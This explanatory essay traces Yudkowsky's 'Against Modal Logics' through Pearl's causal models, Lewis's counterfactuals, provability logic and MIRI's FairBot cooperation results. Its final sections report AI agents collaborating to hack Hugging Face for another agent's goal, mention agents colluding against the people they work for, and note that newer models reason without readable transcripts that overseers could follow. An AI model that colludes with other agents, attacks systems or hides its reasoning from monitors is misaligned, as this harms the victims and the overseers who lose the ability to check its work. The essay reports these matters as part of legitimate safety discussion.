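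The same reader suspected that metaphysicians such as Alvin Plantinga had put Yudkowsky off modal logic, and reported that three standard books on the subject, with thousands of references between them, never mention Plantinga. This supports the narrower reading, although Yudkowsky did not withdraw the essay's complaint about the "proliferation" of modal logics. The argument about possibility also holds, because fixing the meaning of □ in a model doesn't settle what is possible.

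Modal logic also drew criticism within symbolic AI. McCarthy (1997), in *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, argued that it seemed too limited for AI, because people combine several modalities in one sentence ("I want him to believe that I know he has lied") and a program should be able to introduce a new modality as easily as a new predicate. He admitted he had no proof and offered his examples as challenges to modal logicians.

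### Pearl's causal models

Judea Pearl's work on causation, which the essay presents as a success, also uses a formal system with special symbols. A structural causal model has a set of variables and one equation for each variable whose value the model explains. The remaining variables are background conditions. Each equation works like an assignment in a program, because the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and not the other way round. To represent an intervention on a variable, one replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

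The direction of the equations contains information that ordinary logic lacks. Suppose one circuit computes Y as "X or Z" and then W as "not Y", while another computes W as "neither X nor Z" and then Y as "not W". The two circuits always show the same values. But if someone forces Y to 0, W becomes 1 in the first circuit and does not change in the second.

The standard example is a firing squad, which Pearl uses in *Reasoning with Cause and Effect* to separate three questions that sound alike. In a slightly simplified version, a court orders an execution (U = 1) with probability 0.7. Riflemen A and B fire if and only if the court gives the order, and either shot kills the prisoner. The equations are A = U, B = U and D = A or B, where D is the prisoner's death.

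| Question | What to do with the model | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| A did not fire. Did the prisoner die? | Infer that U = 0 | 0 |
| Someone forces A not to fire. Will the prisoner die? | Replace A = U with A = 0 | 0.7 |
| The prisoner died. Would he have died if A had not fired? | Infer that U = 1, then replace A = U with A = 0 | 1 |

In the first case, A's silence is evidence that there was no order, so B did not fire either. In the second, A would have been silent with or without an order, so the silence is not evidence about the order, and B still fires with probability 0.7. In the third, the death shows that there was an order, and B would have obeyed it whatever A did. Pearl calls the three steps of the third calculation abduction (use the evidence to update the background variables), action (replace the equation) and prediction (solve the new model).

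The answers become less obvious if A may also fire out of nervousness, with probability 0.1, independently of the order. The prisoner then dies with probability 0.73, which is 1 minus the 0.3 × 0.9 chance that there is neither an order nor a nervous shot. A's restraint would have saved him only if A fired without an order, which has probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. So if the prisoner is dead, the probability that he would have lived had A not fired is 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4 percent.

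In *Structural counterfactuals*, Pearl (2013) also asks a question much like Yudkowsky's about "could". Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" but reject "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Pearl asks what mental representation and algorithm allow people to agree on this so quickly. He answers that people keep Kennedy's death as a known fact when judging the first sentence, but change the model and run history again when judging the second. He concedes that the evidence for this as a theory of human thinking is mixed, which matters less to an AI builder than to a cognitive scientist.

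### Lewis's closest worlds

David Lewis published the best-known philosophical account of "would" in 1973. On his account, "if A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true at all the worlds closest to ours where A is true. Lewis put almost no limits on what "closest" could mean, except that every world is closest to itself.

The philosopher Kit Fine soon pointed out a problem with this. The sentence "Had Nixon pressed the button, a nuclear war would have started" seems true, but a world where the button happens to be disconnected is much more like ours than one in ruins. Lewis responded in 1979 with a system of priorities that weighs violations of natural law against matches of particular fact. Pearl finds these priorities contrived and says they still give some wrong answers. In a causal model, by contrast, setting the button to "pressed" replaces one equation and leaves the wiring alone,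 so the missiles launch.

Lewis can make the same defence as the modal logicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers developed similarity accounts mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and did not originally aim to say when a particular counterfactual is true. An unspecified closeness relation is no fault in such a study. It becomes a bounce if someone offers it as the explanation of what "would" means, because people may judge which worlds are close by first deciding what would have happened.

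Pearl's account also needs an input, since somebody has to write the equations, but it is a much smaller one than Lewis's. The firing squad has four yes-or-no variables and therefore sixteen possible worlds. Lewis's account could require a separate ranking of the worlds from each one, while Pearl's needs three equations. Experiments can also test the equations. Someone who doubts that A's shot depends on the order can vary the order and watch A, whereas nobody can measure the distance to a world where Nixon pressed the button.

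### How the two logics compare

Despite the differences between these accounts, David Galles and Pearl argued in 1998 that, for models without feedback, the causal approach places no logical restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, checked this claim and found it correct in one sense, though Galles and Pearl's argument did not establish it.

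Halpern compares the accounts in a simple language. The "if" part of a sentence sets one or more variables to particular values, the "then" part gives the value of a variable, and such sentences can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The language excludes "if X or Y were the case" because a causal model does not specify how to evaluate it. A causal model is recursive if its variables can be ordered so that none depends on a later one. Halpern calls a closest-worlds structure recursive if it contains a world for every combination of values, there is always a single closest world, and the variables can be ordered so that supposing a change in a later one never alters an earlier one. He proves that exactly the same sentences are valid in recursive causal models and in recursive closest-worlds structures.

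The restriction on Lewis's structures is necessary because recursive causal models satisfy a law called reversibility, which his structures can otherwise violate. The law says that if setting W to w makes Y equal y, and setting Y to y makes W equal w, then Y must equal y without either setting. Halpern's example has three variables that are all 0 in the actual world. In the closest other world only the first is 1, and in the next closest all three are 1. If the first two were 1, the third would be 1, and if the first and third were 1, the second would be 1. Reversibility therefore requires the second to be 1 when only the first is set to 1, but in Lewis's structure it remains 0.

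The match fails in the other direction for some models with feedback. Halpern arranges three variables in a circle and lets each equal 1 exactly when the one before it is 1 and the one after it is 0. Every intervention on this model has a single solution. Setting X1 to 1 makes X2 equal 1 and X3 equal 0, and the same pattern holds around the circle. No measure of closeness can produce these answers. Suppose X1 is 1 in a closest world where at least one variable is 1. This is also a closest world where X1 is 1, so X2 is 1 there and X3 is 0. But it is then a closest world where X2 is 1, so X3 must be 1, which is a contradiction. Starting from X2 or X3 leads to the same contradiction.

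Galles and Pearl missed this because they set aside one of Lewis's axioms, which has "or" in the "if" part, reasoning that their language could not express it. Halpern shows that a proof can begin and end with sentences of their language and still need an axiom of that kind in the middle. He doubts that the exception matters in practice, since he knows of no interesting real situation that such a model describes. Researchers are still developing the logic for other kinds of model. In *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, Barbero (2026) studies laws that are not functions.

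Sentences with one "if" inside another cause more disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* describes a 2012 example from Rachael Briggs. A captain orders a loyal soldier to shoot a prisoner, the soldier shoots, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, then even without the order the prisoner would have died. The soldier did shoot, but it doesn't follow that the prisoner would have died without the order, because the soldier would then not have fired. A causal model gives this result because supposing that the soldier shoots makes his action no longer depend on the captain's order, even though he did in fact shoot. On Lewis's account, supposing what is already true changes nothing. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* argues that a revised account based on nearness can accommodate the causal models.

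For simple sentences and models without feedback, Pearl's "would" obeys a logic that Lewis's framework already allowed. Setting A to 0 in the firing squad example leads to one particular world, which a philosopher could call the closest. Pearl added a procedure for finding that world. S4 relates to the planner in the same way, since S4 is correct about reachability but doesn't produce the arrows.

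Pearl's interventions also have a modal logic. Halpern writes "if Y were set to y" as a modal operator, [Y = y], and Baltag (2023), in *Causality and Counterfactuals*, treats interventions as dynamic operators, so that replacing an equation is much like running a one-line program. These operators pass the test for the same reason as [a]: one can replace an equation and solve the rest without already knowing what would happen. The essay's best example of a successful reduction is therefore not an argument against modal logic as such.

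### What Pearl leaves unreduced

In 2012 a LessWrong reader objected that Pearl is less ambitious than Yudkowsky about reducing causation. Pearl's theory takes mechanisms, variables, measurements and interventions as its basic notions. On the reader's reconstruction, Yudkowsky wanted to reduce minds to computation, computation to causal arrows, and the arrows to relations between configurations of the physical universe. The last step also matters for his account of "could", because a planner has to run, and a running program is a chain of causes.

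Yudkowsky agreed in another exchange that interventions should not be basic. He argued that a causal model has to be true or false of quarks and electrons, not of universes that don't exist, and that nothing in physics is uncaused in the way an intervention seems to be. Another reader replied that Pearl's book contains two kinds of model. Pearl defines the weaker kind through interventions and the stronger kind through functions like those in the firing squad example. But the stronger kind makes assumptions about things no one can observe, such as whether a person with a headache now would have one if they had taken an aspirin an hour ago.

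The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* similarly calls Pearl's approach non-reductionist, because an intervention is itself a causal process, although it need not involve a human being. In the model, an intervention only replaces an equation, but saying that a real act is an intervention requires a causal claim. Someone who grabs A's rifle, for example, has intervened on A alone only if the grab doesn't affect B or the prisoner by some other route. Pearl explains "would have" in terms of mechanisms, but explaining what makes something a mechanism takes another causal notion. Lewis tried the reverse, defining causes through counterfactuals, and Pearl replies that this is somewhat circular too, because the closeness of possible worlds has to respect causal laws.

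This gap also causes practical trouble in AI. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, complains that existing frameworks give no guidance on how to choose the variables or on which of an agent's behaviours count as interventions, so a human expert has to supply both. Whoever built the firing-squad model already knew to represent orders, shots and deaths. A robot starting from camera images would have to discover this itself, then work out which of its own movements change one variable without disturbing the others.

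## Provability: the modal logic used at MIRI

In April 2013, less than five years after "Against Modal Logics", Yudkowsky and five co-authors met at a workshop of his own institute, MIRI, and used a modal logic to design game-playing programs. They explain in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014) that they chose modal logic because their problem depends on counterfactuals such as "what would they do if I did this", which modal logic was meant to capture.

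The □ in MIRI's logic has a definition, so using it doesn't contradict "Against Modal Logics", despite appearances. In provability logic, or GL, □p means that Peano Arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, has a proof of p. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to give every formula and every proof a code number. We can then calculate whether one number encodes a valid proof of the formula encoded by another, and □p abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number encodes a proof of p". Understanding that sentence requires no prior idea of necessity, so GL passes the same test as dynamic logic.

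Four months before the workshop, Yudkowsky (2012) had restated his demand in *Mixed Reference*, holding that every meaningful statement should reduce to some mixture of physical and logical facts. He criticised modal realism, the view that other possible worlds really exist, for adding a third kind of thing. Provability, unlike those possible worlds, fits within his two kinds, because the existence of a proof is a logical fact.

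### Löb's theorem

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, can prove a good deal about its own proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives three conditions that the logician Martin Löb formulated:

1. If PA proves p, then PA proves □p.
2. PA proves □(p → q) → (□p → □q).
3. PA proves □p → □□p.

The formula □p → p is missing from this list, although anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true. It is missing because, by Löb's theorem (1955), PA proves □p → p for a sentence p only if it already proves p. When p is "0 = 1", for example, □p → p amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, so if PA could prove its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

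The proof uses a sentence ψ that PA can prove equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then p". Gödel's technique for constructing self-referring sentences supplies it. Assume that PA proves □p → p. Then PA also proves each of the following lines:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ → (□ψ → p) | definition of ψ |
| 2 | □ψ → □(□ψ → p) | line 1, conditions 1 and 2 |
| 3 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □p) | line 2, condition 2 |
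| 4 | □ψ → □p | line 3, condition 3 |
| 5 | □ψ → p | line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | ψ | line 5, definition of ψ |
| 7 | □ψ | line 6, condition 1 |
| 8 | p | lines 5 and 7 |

GL adds Löb's theorem to the weakest standard modal logic, K, as the axiom □(□p → p) → □p. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL contains exactly the general laws of provability that PA can prove.

### Two programs that read each other

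*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Standard game theory predicts that both will defect. The workshop studied what happens when the players are programs that can read each other's source code before moving.

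In the 1980s, economists found one way for such programs to cooperate. A program can compare its opponent's code with its own and cooperate only if the two are identical. This is safe but fragile, since adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

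FairBot looks for a proof instead. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise it defects. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The outcome when two FairBots play each other is less obvious, because each needs a proof that the other cooperates. Critch reports that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try a version of this question without hints, and that all of them got it wrong at first. Vladimir Slepnev, whose proof-searching agent appeared earlier, was the first to show that the two programs cooperate.

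Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA can prove the following:

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) and (□B → A) | the programs' code |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | a proof of both is a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | line 4 and Löb's theorem |

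Mutual defection had seemed equally consistent, because if there were no proofs to find, neither program would cooperate. The programs' rule for acting determines which outcome occurs. If two programs instead cooperate unless they can prove that the other defects, the same five-line argument, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that both defect.

The argument uses only the conditions under which each program cooperates. Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases even if they search for proofs in different formal systems.

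### Calculating the outcome with possible worlds

Possible-worlds models offer a quicker way to work out these matches. The worlds are numbered 0, 1, 2, ..., and the worlds accessible from each one are those with lower numbers. No world is accessible from world 0, so every □ statement is true there, including "PA proves that 0 = 1". No world is accessible from itself, so □p → p can be false.

DefectBot is a program that always defects, so "DefectBot cooperates" is false at every world. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot wherever □("DefectBot cooperates") is true. This formula is true at world 0, but only because there is no world to check. It is false at every higher world, because DefectBot defects at world 0, which is accessible from all of them. When two FairBots play each other, both cooperate at world 0. At world 1, each cooperates because the other cooperates at every accessible world,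 and the same reasoning applies at every higher world.

The table shows what the first program in each pair does. CooperateBot always cooperates, and PrudentBot is a more selective relative of FairBot.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects |
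| FairBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | defects |

The last column gives the real outcomes. World 0 behaves as if PA were inconsistent, and world 1 as if PA were consistent but could prove its own inconsistency. Each higher world puts the inconsistency one step further away. If PA is sound, no inconsistency appears at any step in reality, so the real outcome is the one the matches settle on as the world number increases.

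The worlds in this calculation are numbers, and "accessible" means "smaller", so no one has to judge which worlds are possible. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks the results. Slepnev had said in 2010 that such agents could do without modal logic. They can, because GL's □ translates into arithmetic, but the calculation is much shorter in GL. According to *A primer on provability logic*, Slepnev himself later proposed restating one of the decision theories under study at MIRI in GL.

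### PrudentBot and the limits of the result

"Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma" introduces PrudentBot because FairBot cooperates even with CooperateBot, and gets 2 when it could safely get 3 by defecting. The paper defends exploiting CooperateBot with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold could regard the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

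PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. For the second proof, it may also assume that PA is consistent. PA alone cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that statement is false at world 0. Without the assumption, PrudentBot would not even cooperate with a copy of itself.

The question about DefectBot takes the place of "what would they do if I defected?", but the two can have different answers, since an opponent may treat DefectBot differently from a PrudentBot that happened to defect. Barasz and colleagues call provability "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning", which seems generous, because their programs never reason from a premise that is contrary to fact. The programs search for proofs about what one actual program does against another, which avoids the problem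 of logical counterfactuals but doesn't solve it.

PrudentBot is also not the best possible program. If two programs of this family ever behave differently, some third program cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it defects against PrudentBot, which stays safe by defecting against DefectBot. The authors doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they could not turn that judgment into a theorem. They also warn against applying their results directly to people or governments, who cannot read each other's source code.

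FairBot also may never finish running. If no proof exists, it searches through infinitely many candidates and never defects. Critch therefore studied a version that examines only proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs defect if k is too small for any proof to fit. He proved a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. His result also covers two different programs, provided that each searches proofs that are long enough, given the length of its opponent's code.

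The proof shows that a sufficient k exists but does not give its size. Levine's survey for mathematicians, *Math for AI Safety* (2026), lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem. As he states it, the task is to show that a particular proof system meets a condition of Critch's theorem and then apply a repaired version of the cooperation argument. Levine also reports that Duclaux and colleagues have checked proof-based cooperation in the proof-checking language Lean, with software that writes the proofs for given pairs of programs.

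Other researchers have made simulation work. Each program runs its opponent's code but occasionally acts without doing so, which ends the chain of simulations. Advocates consider this more robust than relying on Löb's theorem, and it needs no modal logic.

### What MIRI took from the essay

MIRI also studied provability outside games. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an AI that may build a successor with the same goals. Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The first AI could approve this design if it could prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. This is □p → p again, and by Löb's theorem a consistent AI cannot prove it in general about a proof system as strong as its own. The same theorem makes two FairBots cooperate and produces the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem.

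The method behind this research closely resembles what the essay demands. In *Executable philosophy*, Yudkowsky (2016) requires that the terms of a philosophical analysis be usable in writing a program. His example is a twenty-page paper that explains what makes a chess move good in terms of which moves are "better" than others. Its author would be no closer to writing a program that plays chess. This is the bounce described in different words, and Yudkowsky again blames academic philosophers for not noticing it.

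*Unbounded analysis*, an AI Alignment Forum article about the method, explains why anyone would study programs that need impossibly large computers. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could run it, and 47 years passed before a computer beat the world champion, but Shannon, unlike Poe, understood what the work consisted of. FairBot's endless proof search is meant to be the same kind of progress. The article warns that researchers can still "bounce off" a problem by putting the confusing part into a term that they never say how to compute. One example is a formula for an agent's expected reward "plus" the value of whatever its actions do to its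 own hardware.

None of these texts names "Against Modal Logics" as a source. The earlier guide that *Executable philosophy* mentions is the whole group of posts on reductionism, and the 2014 paper's reference list omits the essay. That paper cites Drescher's *Good and Real*, which the essay recommends, as one inspiration and acknowledges his comments. The evidence supports only the modest conclusion that Yudkowsky brought the same standard to his institute's research, and that the essay was one of several places where he had stated it.

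The standard also changed between the essay and the workshop. The essay called for cognitive science, but nobody at the workshop proposed that human brains search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic. FairBot addresses an engineering question by showing that a certain kind of cooperation is achievable, but it does not explain why cooperation seems reasonable to people.

*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a November 2013 blog post by Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, presents Pearl's work on causation as the model for this kind of translation. It credits the workshop with having mostly turned "superrationality" into mathematics. Superrationality is Douglas Hofstadter's idea that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because they will reach the same answer. But Muehlhauser also warned that people are much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out"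 than at turning mathematics into machines. FairBot illustrates his warning, because it needs its opponent's complete code, while Hofstadter's players needed only to know that they were alike.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. By then its leaders doubted that anyone would solve the technical problem in time. Work on programs that read each other's code continues elsewhere. Levine presents such programs as a simple model of how AI agents might deal with one another, including how they might collude against the people they work for.

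### Systems that nobody wrote

In the comments on the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky asked how a mind represents possible worlds and added, "I can't write an AI until I know this." This turned out to be wrong as a claim about what it takes to produce a capable AI. Today's leading systems can plan long pieces of work and compare courses of action they do not take. Their developers trained large neural networks by adjusting billions of numbers until the outputs improved, and the ability to plan came out of that process without anyone writing a list of actions or a rule for labelling some of them reachable. Evolution had already produced planners without any understanding of how they work, so the claim was open to doubt in 2008 as well.

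MIRI's researchers had stopped relying on the premise in that form long before such systems existed. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He argued for designing a system from the ground up because that would make it safer, as with the software that flies aircraft. Yudkowsky did not insist on understanding every part. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a safe AI could include a vision system trained by statistical learning. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, as long as the learning algorithm was well understood and the component made no decisions about policy. He worried about learned components that choose actions, above all actions that change the AI itself.

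A few months later, in the comments on *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), Rob Bensinger worried that an "ugly" project would succeed without a clean design while others were still looking for one. Yudkowsky worried that such a project might produce an AI that modified itself haphazardly and so had no stable properties that anyone could specify.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, build on this concern in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI systems as grown, not crafted, because engineers understand the training process but not how the resulting system works. They conclude that nobody can make sure such a system will have the goals its developers intended. People can now build a powerful AI without understanding the algorithm behind it, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes the lack of understanding more dangerous.

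Levine's survey gives a recent example of what the lack of understanding means in practice. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents helped hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a goal another AI agent had given them. The investigators relied on transcripts of the agents reasoning in ordinary language about how to do it. Levine notes that engineers often have no other way to follow a system's thinking, and that newer models increasingly reason without producing such text.

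The essay's account of possibility holds up better than its premise about builders. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI would use a label like "possible" because the label helps it predict and steer the world, and training favours whatever helps with that. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks represent things internally, could look for anything like the planner's label "reachable". If they found one, they could check which actions receive it and what happens when someone changes it. Philosophers arguing about the man who cannot bring himself to take a red sweet cannot inspect his list of actions in this way.
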